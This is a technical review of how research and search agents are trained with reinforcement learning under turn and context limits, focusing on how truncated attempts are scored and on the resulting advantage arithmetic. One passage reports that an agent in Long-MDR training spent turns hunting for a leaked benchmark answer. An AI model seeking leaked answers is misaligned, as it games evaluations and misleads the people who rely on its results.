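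Wang and colleagues also found that exploration can shrink for reasons unrelated to the limit. In one of the games, the agent reasoned in varied ways early in training but later repeated the same phrases, and its performance collapsed. One remedy was to train only on the tasks where the agent's results varied most between attempts. With PPO on another game, Frozen Lake, keeping the more variable half of the tasks prevented collapse. A shrinking range of strategies therefore doesn't by itself show that a turn limit is too tight.

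The nearest equivalent for hard questions is a comparison by Nong and colleagues that changes only the context limit. When they cut it from 128,000 to 64,000 tokens, the share of attempts that ended in a valid answer fell from 99.88 to 66.97 per cent.

### From one limit in training to another in use

A low training limit would matter less if the finished agent searched for longer whenever it had more turns. DeepMiner, whose limit rose from 60 turns in training to 100 in tests, did so to some extent. Tang and colleagues found that its accuracy on BrowseComp rose steadily with the number of tool calls they allowed. At about 60 calls it overtook DeepSeek-V3.1, which is more than 20 times its size and scores 30.0 per cent, and at 100 it reached 33.5 per cent. Roughly the last three points therefore came from searches longer than its training limit allowed.

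Dropping older tool responses probably helps DeepMiner to continue, because its input at turn 90 looks much like its input at turn 50. When Tang and colleagues applied the same method to gpt-oss-120b without further training, that model also used nearly 100 turns and scored 33.3 per cent. Some models can evidently use a high limit without this kind of training, though the way OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b to use tools may have helped.

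Chen, Zhu and colleagues report a larger gain in *Search More, Think Less* (2026). They trained their agent, SMTL, with up to 120 turns. It scored 43.6 per cent on BrowseComp with a limit of 100 turns and 48.6 per cent with a limit of 300, although another table in the paper gives the lower score as 44.6. On GAIA, where most questions need shorter searches, the higher limit added only 0.9 points.

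*MiroThinker* (2025) describes an agent that can make up to 600 tool calls on one question within a context of 256,000 tokens. Reinforcement learning made its searches longer and raised its accuracy by 8 to 10 points compared with the version trained only to imitate demonstrations. The 600-call limit applies to the finished agent, so by itself it doesn't show whether the agent goes beyond what it practised in training.

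The agents in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* gained almost nothing from extra turns. The *Search-R1* agent trained with 4 turns still made about 1.7 searches when it was allowed 32 turns, and its score stayed at 49.5 per cent. The questions were easy, so it probably had no reason to search more.

Lowering the limit after training reduced scores far more. The *Search-R1* agent trained with 32 turns scored 43.3 per cent with all 32 and 22.1 per cent with 4. The score of the agent trained with 8 turns fell from 44.3 to 21.0 per cent. The prompt specifies only that the agent may call its tools several times, so neither agent could predict when its turns would run out. The scores of the GiGPO agents, which rarely searched more than twice, barely changed.

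The training limit therefore affects how an agent searches, even when the agent seldom reaches it. The successful cases of transfer had training limits that were already high, at 60 or 120 turns, so they don't show that an agent trained with ten turns would make good use of a hundred.

Another approach is to train the agent for a range of limits from the start. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) draws a random budget for each question and gives the agent feedback about it during the attempt. All the attempts in a group have the same budget, so each is scored against others with the same limit. A right answer earns 1, minus a penalty if the attempt went over budget, and the system adjusts the penalty for each budget during training. This gives the agent a reason to plan longer searches when it has more turns.

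*AdaTurn* (2026) tackles the same problem for agents that examine images over several turns, by training them to give a final answer when their turns run out. These agents outperform an earlier agent, Mini-o3, on nearly all visual-search tests with a limit of 4 turns, and mostly keep their lead with a limit of 32. Most of the improvement comes from practising the final answer. Some of the damage from a lower limit may therefore come from agents not knowing how to finish, rather than from learning to search in the wrong way.

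### When extra turns are wasted

*Search More, Think Less* also contains the strongest evidence against high limits. Its team tested the finished SMTL agent on BrowseComp with limits from 50 to 300 turns. As the limit rose, the median length of successful searches hardly changed, while that of failed searches rose almost exactly in line with the limit, which means that most failed searches ran until they reached it.

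The extra turns were therefore an inefficient way to raise accuracy. Raising the limit from 100 to 300 increased the average search from 60.4 turns to 150.7 and accuracy by five points. That is about 1,800 extra turns for each additional right answer, compared with about 140 turns per right answer under the lower limit. A developer who trained with the higher limit would need a similar number of extra turns for each additional success, over many thousands of attempts.

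Those successes may still be useful. They may barely affect the median, because only about a tenth of the right answers at 300 turns were new, too few to move it much even if those searches were very long. The paper concludes that the higher limit helps on difficult questions by giving the agent time to abandon an unpromising line of search and try another. A rare success on a hard question also matters more in training than in a test, since the agent can learn from a group of attempts that would otherwise all have scored zero.

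The short successes partly reflect how the team trained the agent. When several demonstrations answered the same question correctly, the team kept only the shortest. It also required demonstrations to average at least three tool calls per turn, so the agent learned to investigate several parts of a question at once. In one example, the agent found the key fact in 8 turns, while the 30-billion-parameter version of *MiroThinker*, which makes one call at a time, took 16.

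This also changes the meaning of the paper's main comparison. With a limit of 100, SMTL averaged 60.4 turns on BrowseComp and scored slightly higher than that *MiroThinker* agent, which averaged 206. But SMTL made 3.5 tool calls per turn, or about 211 per question, so it did roughly as much searching as the *MiroThinker* agent. The comparison therefore shows only that an agent can use far fewer turns while doing about the same amount of searching.

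The value of extra turns also depends on how much the agent retrieves in each one. When each search returned 4 results, raising the limit from 100 turns to 300 improved SMTL's accuracy from 36.6 to 43.8 per cent, a gain of 7.2 points. With 8 results per search, the gain was about 5 points. Doubling the results from 4 to 8 while keeping the limit at 100 turns also added about 5 points.

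## How is a trajectory that reaches the limit scored?

An attempt that reaches the limit has no final answer to compare with the reference, so developers need a separate rule for scoring it. GRPO compares each attempt's score with the rest of its group, so the score of a truncated attempt also changes how strongly training reinforces the finished attempts that are right and discourages those that are wrong.

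Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at a question. Two end in a right answer and earn 1, three end in a wrong answer and earn 0, and three reach the limit. The table gives the group-relative advantage of each attempt under six possible rules.

| Rule for truncated attempts | Right answers | Wrong answers | Truncated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score 0, like a wrong answer | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
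| Score −1 | +1.44 | +0.16 | −1.12 |
| Score 0, then mask | +1.73 | −0.58 | no update |
| Remove before averaging | +1.22 | −0.82 | no update |
| Force an answer (one of the three is right) | +1.29 | −0.77 | +1.29 or −0.77 |
| Penalty that grows near the limit | +1.61 | −0.11 | −0.96 |

The last two columns matter most for an agent whose search has stalled. It can either guess and risk a wrong answer or keep searching and risk running out of turns.

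### The same score as a wrong answer

Wan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*, give the plainest version of the zero-reward rule:

$$R = \begin{cases} \text{quality of the answer}, & \text{if the agent answers within the limits} \\ 0, & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Their 7-billion-parameter agent is limited to 10 turns and 32,000 tokens. Reaching either limit ends the attempt with a reward of 0, and so does a malformed tool call. Tang and colleagues use a reward of 1 or 0, so an attempt without an answer presumably gets 0 as well.

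In the example, the three truncated attempts then have the same advantage as the three wrong answers, −0.58. However, a guess has some chance $g$ of being right. Suppose an agent that keeps searching has a chance $s$ of finding the right answer in time and otherwise runs out of turns. Continuing earns more on average when $s > g$. An agent whose guess would be right 10 per cent of the time should therefore keep searching if its chance of finding the answer in time is above 10 per cent, which is sensible if the limit will also apply to the finished agent.

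Small scoring details can upset this balance. Wan and colleagues first graded answers by F1, a measure of word overlap that gives partial credit to some wrong answers. If the three wrong answers in the example each scored 0.2, their advantage would be −0.31 and the truncated attempts' would be −0.81, so a wrong answer would be penalized less than a truncated attempt. Wan and colleagues later replaced F1 with a language-model judge.

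A bonus for correct formatting has a similar effect. *TRACE* (2026), a recipe for search agents, checks answers for an exact match and adds a small reward if they are well-formed. Because GRPO subtracts the group average, a bonus of 0.1 for every well-formed answer is equivalent to a penalty of 0.1 for every attempt without one. Wan and colleagues found format rewards unnecessary.

### A penalty for not answering

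Other developers penalise missing answers openly. Zheng, McKee and colleagues (2025), in *Goal-Directed Search Outperforms Goal-Agnostic Memory Compression in Long-Context Memory Tasks*, train an agent to search the records of long conversations instead of the web. It has up to 20 turns, and its reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} J \times F_1, & \text{if the agent submits an answer} \\ -1, & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

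Here $J$ is 1 if a language model judges the answer correct and 0 if not, and $F_1$ measures the answer's word overlap with the reference. Zheng and colleagues want the agent to learn when it has enough information to answer, so that it doesn't search indefinitely.

The penalty discourages endless searching, but it can also reinforce wrong answers. In the example, three scores of −1 lower the average reward to −0.125. A wrong answer scores 0, which is now above average, so its advantage is +0.16. The effect can be stronger in Zheng and colleagues' own scheme, because a right answer worded differently from the reference earns less than 1. If the two right answers in the example earned 0.5 each, the wrong ones would have an advantage of +0.41.

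In general, suppose that $c$ of $G$ attempts are right and earn 1, that $t$ are truncated, and that the penalty is $p$. The average reward is

$$\frac{c - pt}{G}$$

and training reinforces wrong answers whenever this is negative. With a penalty of 1, that happens when truncated attempts outnumber right answers. This is probably common early in training. The small model that Jayadas and colleagues trained gave no valid answer in 72 to 75 per cent of its first attempts. At that rate about six attempts in a group of eight have no answer, so at most two can be right, and a penalty of 1 would reinforce any wrong answer in the group.

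The effect is clearest in a group with no right answer. Suppose five attempts are wrong and three are truncated. If all eight get zero reward, the agent learns nothing from the group. With the penalty, the wrong answers have an advantage of +0.77 and the truncated attempts have an advantage of −1.29, so the group contributes to the update, but the agent can only learn from it to give an answer.

A smaller penalty doesn't help in such a group. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which shrinks along with the penalty, so a penalty of 0.2 produces the same two advantages as a penalty of 1. Wan and colleagues prefer RLOO, which compares each reward with the average of the other attempts and skips the division. With RLOO, the wrong answers would get an advantage of +0.43 with a penalty of 1 and only +0.09 with a penalty of 0.2.

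The penalty also changes the choice for the agent whose search has stalled. Continuing now earns more than guessing only if

$$s > \frac{g + p}{1 + p}$$

With a penalty of 1 and a 10 per cent chance of guessing right, the agent needs a better than 55 per cent chance of success to justify another search, compared with 10 per cent under zero reward. That threshold may suit Zheng and colleagues' task, where the answer is usually somewhere in a single conversation, but few searches on a hard web question would meet it halfway through. Their agent's accuracy rose from 48.6 to 66.8 per cent with training, but that gain reflects the whole training method and doesn't show how much the penalty contributed.

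### Left out of the update but counted in the average

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SynPlanResearch-R1*, treat truncated attempts as "void". Their agent has 8 turns, and 10 to 15 per cent of its attempts exceed the turn or token limit, or about two in each group of 16. The system gives each void attempt a small negative reward and includes it in the group's average and standard deviation. It then masks every token of the attempt. If $\mathcal{U}$ is the set of void attempts in a group, the rule is

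$$R_i = -\alpha \quad \text{and} \quad m_{i,t} = 0 \ \text{for every token } t, \qquad \text{if } i \in \mathcal{U}$$

where $\alpha$ is 0.2 and the mask $m_{i,t}$ multiplies each token's contribution to the update. Void attempts therefore change the advantages of the finished attempts, but training neither reinforces nor discourages anything the agent wrote in them.

The table shows a simpler case, where masked attempts score 0 and finished attempts have the same advantages as under the zero-reward rule. Zeng and colleagues instead give 1.2 to a fully right answer in the correct format, 0 to a wrong answer in the correct format, and −0.2 to a void attempt. With these rewards, the advantages in the example change slightly, to +1.71 for right answers and −0.40 for wrong ones. The negative score slightly raises the advantage of wrong answers, even though the attempts that received it are masked.

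With masking, training penalizes running out of turns less than a wrong answer. A masked attempt has no effect on the update, just like an attempt whose reward equals the group average. In the simpler case that average is 0.25, while a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right has an expected reward of only 0.1, so training discourages it on average. Training favours guessing over running out of turns only when the guess has a better than 25 per cent chance of being right, or about 19 per cent with Zeng and colleagues' rewards. Truncated attempts may still become rarer during training, because other outcomes become less likely as right answers become more likely.

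Zeng and colleagues' negative score for void attempts could reinforce wrong answers in groups without a right answer. Take a group of 16 in which 14 answers are entirely wrong and two attempts are void. The average reward is slightly below zero, so each wrong answer has an advantage of +0.38. The void attempts are masked, so the update only reinforces wrong answers. Scoring void attempts 0 would avoid this, because all 16 rewards would be equal and the group would have no effect.

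The rule applies only to attempts that would have needed more room. If the agent makes a malformed tool call, the system stops the attempt and gives it the same −0.2, but doesn't mask it. If it were masked, training wouldn't directly discourage malformed calls. In an earlier version, the system returned an error message and let the agent continue, and the 4-billion-parameter model often collapsed after about 40 training steps, producing large numbers of malformed calls.

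Masking of this kind was already in use for mathematical reasoning. *DAPO* (2025), a training method from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, calls it overlong filtering. kalomaze points out in *Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs* that DAPO computes the group's advantages before it masks the long attempts, so those attempts still affect the baseline for the others.

### Removed before the averages are taken

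A developer can instead discard truncated attempts before computing the advantages. If $V$ is the set of attempts that finished, the advantage becomes

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}_{j \in V}(R_j)}{\operatorname{std}_{j \in V}(R_j)}, \qquad i \in V$$

In the example, five attempts remain and two of them are right, so the average reward is 0.4. Right answers have an advantage of +1.22 and wrong answers have one of −0.82. Compared with masking, training reinforces the right answers less and discourages the wrong ones more. A guess now does better than running out of turns only if it has more than a 40 per cent chance of being right.

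Removing truncated attempts before computing advantages improves accuracy among the attempts that finish, but it gives the agent no credit for finishing more often. Suppose two of eight attempts are right and the other six are truncated. Under zero reward or masking, the two right answers each have an advantage of +1.73. Under removal, they are the only attempts left and have equal rewards, so their advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from them. Such groups are likely on questions that need long searches.

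Nguyen, Pandit and colleagues (2025), in *SFR-DeepResearch*, remove truncated and badly formatted trajectories from the buffer before using it for an update. They don't specify whether they do this before or after computing the group averages. If they do it after, this works like masking. They also drop some of the remaining trajectories, at random or by simple rules, to keep the ratio of positive to negative trajectories in each group within a set range.

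### Made to answer

The system can also make the agent answer at the limit and score that answer like any other. If none of the three forced answers in the example is right, the advantages are the same as under zero reward. If one is right, the group has three right answers out of eight, and the searches that led to the forced right answer have an advantage of +1.29 instead of the −0.58 they would have under zero reward.

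*When Deep Research Agents Stagnate* (2026) describes two ways of forcing an answer during evaluation. Alibaba's Tongyi agent is told to answer once it reaches the context limit. The paper uses a similar instruction to test what agents would answer at earlier points in a search, and it lets them reply that they have no candidate so that they don't invent one from too little evidence. A training recipe that allowed this reply would need a score for it.

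*Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) uses a firmer method in one of its simulated tasks. When the agent has used all its steps, the system writes the opening words of the agent's next reply as a submission, so the agent can only fill in the answer. If a developer used this in training, the loss mask would have to exclude those opening words, since the agent didn't write them.

The same paper reports that, in the episodes one of its agents left unanswered, the agent already had enough evidence to answer at some turns. In 91 per cent of those turns, its reasoning hit a cap of 8,192 tokens, and it then took further steps instead of answering. At least some of these agents' failures may therefore come from not finishing, and forcing an answer could recover them.

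The image agents in *AdaTurn* already practise this in training. The system must intervene before the context is full so that there is room for the answer.

If the system forces an answer at the limit, the agent loses nothing by searching until then, as long as more evidence doesn't make its final guess worse. Training with this rule teaches the agent to make good use of incomplete evidence, but gives it little reason to stop early.

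### A penalty that starts before the limit

The rules so far make no distinction between an answer given early and one given just before the limit. *DAPO* introduces a penalty that grows as the limit approaches. For a response $y$ of length $|y|$,

$$R_{\text{length}}(y) = \begin{cases} 0, & |y| \le L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}} \\[4pt] \dfrac{(L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}}) - |y|}{L_{\text{cache}}}, & L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}} < |y| \le L_{\max} \\[4pt] -1, & |y| > L_{\max} \end{cases}$$

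The limit $L_{\max}$ is 20,480 tokens, and the penalty applies over the last 4,096 tokens ($L_{\text{cache}}$). A response of 16,384 tokens therefore loses nothing, one of 18,432 loses 0.5, and one that reaches the limit loses 1.

DAPO adds this penalty to a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, so a truncated response gets −2. In the example, if both right answers come well before the limit, their advantage is +1.61, while wrong answers get −0.11 and truncated attempts get −0.96. Wrong answers stay slightly below average because the largest length penalty is only half the difference between the rewards for right and wrong answers. Training would reinforce wrong answers only if there were more than twice as many truncated attempts as right answers.

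The penalty also reduces the reward for long correct answers. If one of the two correct answers took 18,432 tokens, its advantage would be +1.34, compared with +1.80 for the shorter one. Training would still reinforce the longer answer, but less strongly. A correct answer at the limit would receive a reward of 0, which is still more than the −1 for a short wrong answer.

DAPO's experiments are on mathematics, where the model writes the whole response itself. A research agent can use up most of its context on web pages, so a penalty on total length would partly punish it for opening long ones. A developer could apply the same formula to turns. With a limit of 100 turns and the penalty applied over the last 20, an agent that answered correctly on turn 90 would lose half a point.

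*Traverse* (Ma, Aster and colleagues, 2026) trains a research agent with separate penalties for tool use, trajectory length and consumption of its token budget. After every tool response, the system shows the agent how many tokens and turns it has used and how many remain.

*SearchArt* penalises short attempts as well as long ones. Its reward depends on the share of the maximum turns that an attempt uses. The reward is low for attempts that stop very early, rises to a constant level across a middle range, and falls again for attempts that come too close to the maximum. Penalising short attempts counters the tendency to stop early that a penalty on length alone could create. The design also assumes that the right number of turns is similar across questions, although an easy question may need only one or two.

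### How much a long attempt counts

Truncated attempts are usually among the longest in a group, so their influence also depends on how the training system averages over tokens. In standard GRPO, a token in attempt $i$ has the first of these weights, while DAPO uses the second:

$$\frac{1}{G\,|o_i|} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{\sum_{j=1}^{G} |o_j|}$$

where $|o_i|$ is the number of tokens the agent wrote in attempt $i$. The first gives every attempt equal weight, so each token in a long attempt counts for less. The second gives every token equal weight, so a long attempt counts for more.

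Weighting each token equally, rather than each attempt, can give truncated attempts much more influence on the update. Suppose each finished attempt in the example contains 2,000 tokens of the agent's own text and each truncated one contains 8,000. The truncated attempts make up 38 per cent of the update with equal weight per attempt, but 71 per cent with equal weight per token. With equal weight per token, a rule that scores them 0 or −1 therefore pushes much harder against whatever the agent wrote in them.

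DAPO uses equal token weights partly because the usual method did too little to discourage long responses full of repetition and gibberish. Nguyen and colleagues report the opposite problem in their research agent. When every step of a search counted equally, long attempts dominated the update, and the agent began to repeat identical tool calls. Its tool use rose quickly while its reward fell. They therefore divide the advantage by the number of steps:

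$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G) \cdot T_i}$$

where $T_i$ is the number of steps in attempt $i$. A right answer with an advantage of +1.22 before this division would have +0.24 for each step of a five-step search and +0.03 for each step of a forty-step search.

Nguyen and colleagues report that long failures became more common even when they were penalised. It isn't obvious why, since a negative advantage should make the steps in those attempts less likely. One possible explanation is that long successes also had more weight, and the update reinforced any repeated calls they contained. In any case, the effect of a penalty depends on how much weight long attempts have, as well as on the score.

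### Attempts that end and attempts that are interrupted

Researchers in reinforcement learning faced a similar problem before there were research agents. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two kinds of task. In some, the time limit is part of the task, as in a game that lasts a fixed number of moves, and no more reward is possible when time runs out. In others, the developer imposes a limit only to make training practical. Treating the reward after the cutoff as zero is then a mistake, because the agent could have earned more if it had continued.

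Pardo and colleagues' solution for the second kind is to use a learned estimate of the missing reward. Many algorithms train a value function $\hat{v}(s)$, which predicts how much reward the agent will go on to earn from a situation $s$. After a step that earns reward $r$ and leads to situation $s'$, the training target is

$$y = \begin{cases} r, & \text{if the task itself has ended} \\ r + \gamma\,\hat{v}(s'), & \text{otherwise, including when time runs out} \end{cases}$$

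where $\gamma$ is a factor, usually just below 1, that gives later rewards slightly less weight. Using one estimate to improve another in this way is called bootstrapping. Farama's *Handling Time Limits*, a page of documentation for the Gym software toolkit, gives the same instruction to programmers: bootstrap when an attempt is truncated, but not when it terminates.

Pardo and colleagues show the effect in a small grid with two goals, worth 50 and 20 points. Each move loses a point, and each attempt lasts at most three steps. An ordinary agent learned to head for the nearer goal, even when it couldn't get there in time. An agent whose input included the remaining time learned to stay still when neither goal was within reach. A third agent used bootstrapping when time ran out and learned to always go for the goal worth 50, which is the best policy without a limit. In another test, a simulated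 hopping robot was trained with bootstrapping in attempts of 200 steps and learned to hop for at least a million steps.

Suppose a research agent is cut off just after finding the key document, when the value function predicts a 60 per cent chance of a right answer. The zero-reward rule would score the attempt as a complete failure, while bootstrapping with no discount would score it as 0.6.

Whether zero is a fair score for a missing answer depends on how people will use the agent. It is fair if the finished agent will have the same limit as in training, because the limit is then part of the task. In that case, Pardo and colleagues recommend telling the agent how much time remains, as Ma and colleagues do. In one of Pardo and colleagues' tests, a simulated driver that could see the remaining time learned when to switch from safe moves to risky overtaking. The equivalent for a research agent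 would be to guess on the last turn. An agent that keeps its whole history in context could work out how many turns remain by counting those it has used, but only if the limit stays the same.

If an agent will have more turns or context in use than it had in training, reaching the training limit doesn't show that an attempt would have failed. Tang and colleagues' DeepMiner, for example, had 60 turns in training and 100 in tests. Some of the attempts that ran out at turn 60 might have succeeded by turn 100, and scoring them zero trains the agent as though they had failed.

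GRPO can't correct this directly because it has no value function. Its only estimate of expected reward is the group's average for the question, which doesn't take into account what happened during an attempt. The average is the same for an attempt that was one page away from the answer as for one that was stuck in a loop, so it can't be used to estimate the reward either would have earned by continuing.

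PPO trains a value function, so a research agent trained with PPO could in principle use bootstrapping, but the estimate might be poor. In Pardo and colleagues' grid, the agent can pass through the same square on its first step or its last, so the training data includes what usually happens after that square. A research agent that keeps everything in context has a nearly full context only near the limit, where every attempt stops. The value function would have to predict what follows without any training examples of it. Pardo and colleagues warn that bootstrapping needs reliable predictions, and recommend varied starting points to provide enough experience.

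Another way to estimate the missing reward is to continue the attempt several times from the point of interruption and average the results. Nguyen and colleagues do something similar to give the agent more practice with situations that occur only late in long searches. They start new groups of attempts from partly finished ones, and the average reward of each group estimates how promising the unfinished search was. They don't use this estimate to score truncated attempts. Doing so would mean running a new group of continuations, each allowed to go past the original limit, for every attempt that reached it.

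## Should truncated trajectories be left out of the update?

Developers disagree about whether an agent should learn from attempts that hit a limit. Some leave these attempts out, arguing that hitting a limit is weak evidence that the agent searched badly and that punishing long attempts can make training unstable. Others count them as failures, arguing that the agent needs a reason to finish. Only one published experiment on a search agent appears to isolate this choice. Its results support leaving the attempts out, but it compared doing so with a penalty rather than a score of zero.

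### Why some developers leave them out

Zeng and colleagues regard an attempt stopped at a limit as incomplete rather than wrong. Scoring it as a failure would also discourage any searches that had brought it closer to the answer.

Tang and colleagues reproduce an attempt from the training of *Long-MDR* that nearly failed this way. The agent had a picture of an event at a hotel and had to find out how many red life rings hang beside the hotel's cliff-side pool. It used all 75 of its turns, spending most of them trying to identify the people in the picture or searching for pools with life rings, and several more looking for the question and its answer in a public benchmark. In its last two searches, it described the pool and then named the Hotel du Cap-Eden-Roc, before giving the right answer, two. With a limit of 73 turns, it would have done almost all the same work without reaching an answer.

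The example also partly supports the other side. Most of those 73 turns achieved little, so discouraging them would have done little harm. Because the attempt succeeded, training would normally have reinforced all 73, including the search for a leaked answer.

The second argument for exclusion is that it makes training more stable. Nguyen and colleagues report that without their filtering, training was unstable and prone to collapse. Their filter does more than drop truncated trajectories, though, and they didn't test its parts separately, so the benefit may come from another part of the filter.

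They did test their other safeguard, which divides each attempt's advantage by its number of steps. In training curves for their 8-billion-parameter agent, the score on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions, fell without the division and rose with it. Training with the complete recipe raised the agent's score on that benchmark from 9.9 to 13.2 per cent, and on Frames from 58.8 to 63.3, but it is unclear how much of these gains came from the division.

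The run without the division suggests that a failure score doesn't reliably discourage long failures. If so, there is less to gain from keeping them in the update. But the division reduces the influence of long attempts without discarding any, and an agent trained with it might not have needed the filter.

The clipping in PPO and GRPO may add to the instability, because it limits updates less when an advantage is negative. Suppose a token has become five times as likely since the agent wrote it. Clipping stops the update from making the token even more likely if the attempt succeeded, but it doesn't apply if the attempt failed, and the update against the token is then five times as strong as it would have been at the original probability. Truncated attempts are especially exposed to this in asynchronous training, where long attempts often contain text from older versions of the model.

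*Glasseek* (2026), a recipe for search agents, offers indirect evidence that truncation can harm training. Reinforcement learning without context compaction lowered a 9-billion-parameter agent's BrowseComp score from 55.5 to 47, although it raised scores on three other benchmarks. The team attributes the drop to long searches that overran the context in both training and testing. They didn't vary how those attempts were scored in this comparison, so it's unclear whether leaving them out would have helped.

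### The experiment on a search agent

Zeng and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter agent once with truncated attempts masked out of the update and once with them included as negative examples. Both runs count these attempts in the group averages, so the comparison should isolate the effect of the mask. The table also includes a run with a lower turn limit, for scale. Scores are out of 100, and GAIA scores allow four attempts per question.

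| Training | Multi-hop questions | GPQA | WebWalkerQA | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated attempts masked, 8 turns | 65.0 | 47.5 | 47.4 | 51.0 |
| Truncated attempts penalised, 8 turns | 63.1 | 45.7 | 43.2 | 49.7 |
| Truncated attempts masked, 6 turns | 62.4 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 50.2 |

Masking improved all four scores by between 1.3 and 4.2 points, roughly as much as the agent gained from having eight turns instead of six. The tests used the same limits as training, so an agent that often failed to finish would have scored lower. The agent trained with masking still did better, which is hard to reconcile with the view that masking always leaves an agent badly prepared for real use.

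However, the table gives one score per benchmark with no measure of spread, and two training runs with identical settings could differ by a few points. The four results point in the same direction, but they are less convincing because they all come from the same pair of agents. The comparison also omits how often each agent ran out of turns or tokens in the tests, which would show directly whether masking had made the agent less likely to finish.

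The penalty in this experiment was also harsher than it looks. Suppose that in a group of 16 attempts, four are fully right, ten are entirely wrong and two are truncated. With Zeng and colleagues' rewards, each wrong attempt has an advantage of −0.51 and each truncated one −0.88. If the other 14 are all entirely wrong, each truncated attempt has an advantage of −2.65, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the small gap between its reward of −0.2 and the others' 0.

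Without the mask, training therefore discouraged long searches most on the questions the agent had not yet learned to answer. With a plain score of zero instead of the penalty, the same group would have had no effect. The experiment is good evidence that masking works better than this penalty, but it doesn't show whether masking works better than a score of zero.

### Why others keep them in

kalomaze's main objection is that nobody filters an agent's attempts once it is in use. If it runs out of turns, the user gets no answer. The chance that a user gets a right answer is

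$$P(\text{right}) = P(\text{finishes}) \times P(\text{right} \mid \text{finishes})$$

Removing truncated attempts before computing the advantages trains the agent only to be right when it finishes. For example, one agent might finish half of its attempts and get 60 per cent of those right, while another finishes 95 per cent and gets 40 per cent of those right. The second is right in 38 per cent of all its attempts and the first in only 30 per cent, but training on finished attempts alone would favour the first. Masking truncated attempts after computing the averages is less extreme, but it doesn't directly discourage running out of turns or context either.

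The argument depends on the agent having the same limit in use as in training. If the finished agent has a higher limit, as DeepMiner did, scoring truncated attempts as failures also trains it for a limit that will no longer apply.

kalomaze's evidence comes from training models to reason, mostly on mathematics, not from search. The essay quotes the documentation of verl, a library for reinforcement learning, on the experiments behind DAPO, the 2025 method that introduced overlong filtering. According to the documentation, most of those experiments, including the most successful one, did not use the filter, because it was "somehow overlapping" with the penalty for long responses. kalomaze rejects the idea that the two are interchangeable, since only the penalty gives the model a reason to finish sooner. DAPO's best result therefore came from a run that penalised excessive length and left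 the long responses in. kalomaze adds that many public implementations omit the penalty.

The essay's other example is Open-R1, a project by the AI company Hugging Face. Its team called overlong filtering essential to stability, but then found that rewards rose in training while scores on separate tests fell. The team reported that increasing the batch from 32 prompts to 128 largely solved this. But kalomaze reads the team's graphs as showing that, on one set of problems, training collapsed with 32 prompts, held up with 64 and seemed to be heading for collapse again with 128. kalomaze suspects the filter but acknowledges that too many other things could have caused the decline.

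kalomaze also argues that excluding long attempts makes a model worse at hard problems, since these usually need more reasoning. But one of the essay's suggested alternatives is to cut long attempts off and count them as failures, and this could do the same damage more directly. Exclusion only ignores a long, unfinished attempt at a hard problem, whereas a failure score teaches the model to avoid attempts like it.

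### Attempts that had already succeeded

*SWE-Master* (2026), a recipe for agents that fix software bugs, allowed up to 150 turns, 108,000 tokens and an hour and a half per attempt. Early in training, about 20 per cent of attempts ran out of turns or tokens, often because the agent kept writing and revising tests instead of submitting its work. These truncated attempts initially scored zero. The average reward fell, and training eventually collapsed.

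The team then checked the code from the truncated attempts and found that 24.3 per cent of these attempts had already fixed the bug. About 5 per cent of all attempts were therefore successes that training treated as failures.

The team reports that training also collapsed when they masked truncated attempts, unlike in the training of DeepSWE, an earlier coding agent. One possible reason is that they sampled only four attempts per task. If each attempt has a 20 per cent chance of truncation, 59 per cent of groups of four lose at least one attempt to the mask, and 18 per cent lose two or more. Zeng and colleagues sample 16 attempts and lose about two, which leaves about 14 to compare.

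The rule that worked submitted the agent's code as it stood when the agent reached its limit, and halved the reward if the code passed the tests. An agent that submits a working fix by itself gets the full reward of 1, so finishing still earns more. In the earlier example of eight attempts, if one of the three forced answers is right, that answer gets an advantage of +0.44. The two right answers that the agent submitted by itself get +1.60, and all the wrong ones get −0.73.

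This comparison changes more than the exclusion rule. Forced submission also recovers hidden successes, gives every attempt a real score and keeps some pressure to finish, and any of these might explain the improvement. The result also doesn't carry over directly to search, because a coding agent's unfinished work is already in the files, where tests can check it, while a research agent's conclusion may exist only in its reasoning until the system prompts it for an answer.

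### Charging for specific behaviour

In *Long-MDR*, Tang and colleagues take an intermediate approach, keeping failed attempts in the update and deducting 0.10 for each of several unwanted behaviors. One is reaching the token limit for a single turn without making a tool call or giving a correct answer. This limit is separate from the turn and context limits on the whole attempt.

The deduction applies only to unsuccessful attempts, so the agent loses nothing for reasoning at great length if it then answers correctly. Successful attempts are also exempt from two other deductions, one for stopping after fewer than three tool calls and one for repeating stock phrases that suggest the reasoning has stalled. A fourth deduction, for repeated or nearly identical searches, applies even to correct answers. An attempt that finds a fully correct answer without the system having to insist on a tool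 call gets a bonus of 0.10, enough to cancel one deduction.

These deductions can't take an attempt's total reward below zero, so an attempt whose answer earns no credit loses nothing for using up a turn's tokens. They lower the reward only when the answer earns partial credit, for example from 0.5 to 0.4. An attempt that reaches the turn limit with no answer presumably scores zero, the same as an attempt with a completely wrong answer.

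The training algorithm also keeps the penalty small. Tang and colleagues use RLOO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a deduction of 0.10 lowers that attempt's advantage by 0.10 and raises those of the other 15 by less than 0.01 each. In Zeng and colleagues' experiment, the division could turn a difference of 0.2 into an advantage of −2.65. Tang and colleagues don't report a run without the deductions, so it is unclear how much they help.

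### When exclusion is likely to help

The rule matters little if truncation is rare. Nong and colleagues tested several agents with the same tools and interaction limits. MiroThinker-1.7-mini gave a valid answer in only 59.85 per cent of attempts. Qwen3.5-9B, the base model for their own agent, did so in 87.60 per cent, and the trained agent in 99.88 per cent. Truncation does not account for every missing answer, but even if it did, the rule would affect only about one in 800 of the trained agent's attempts.

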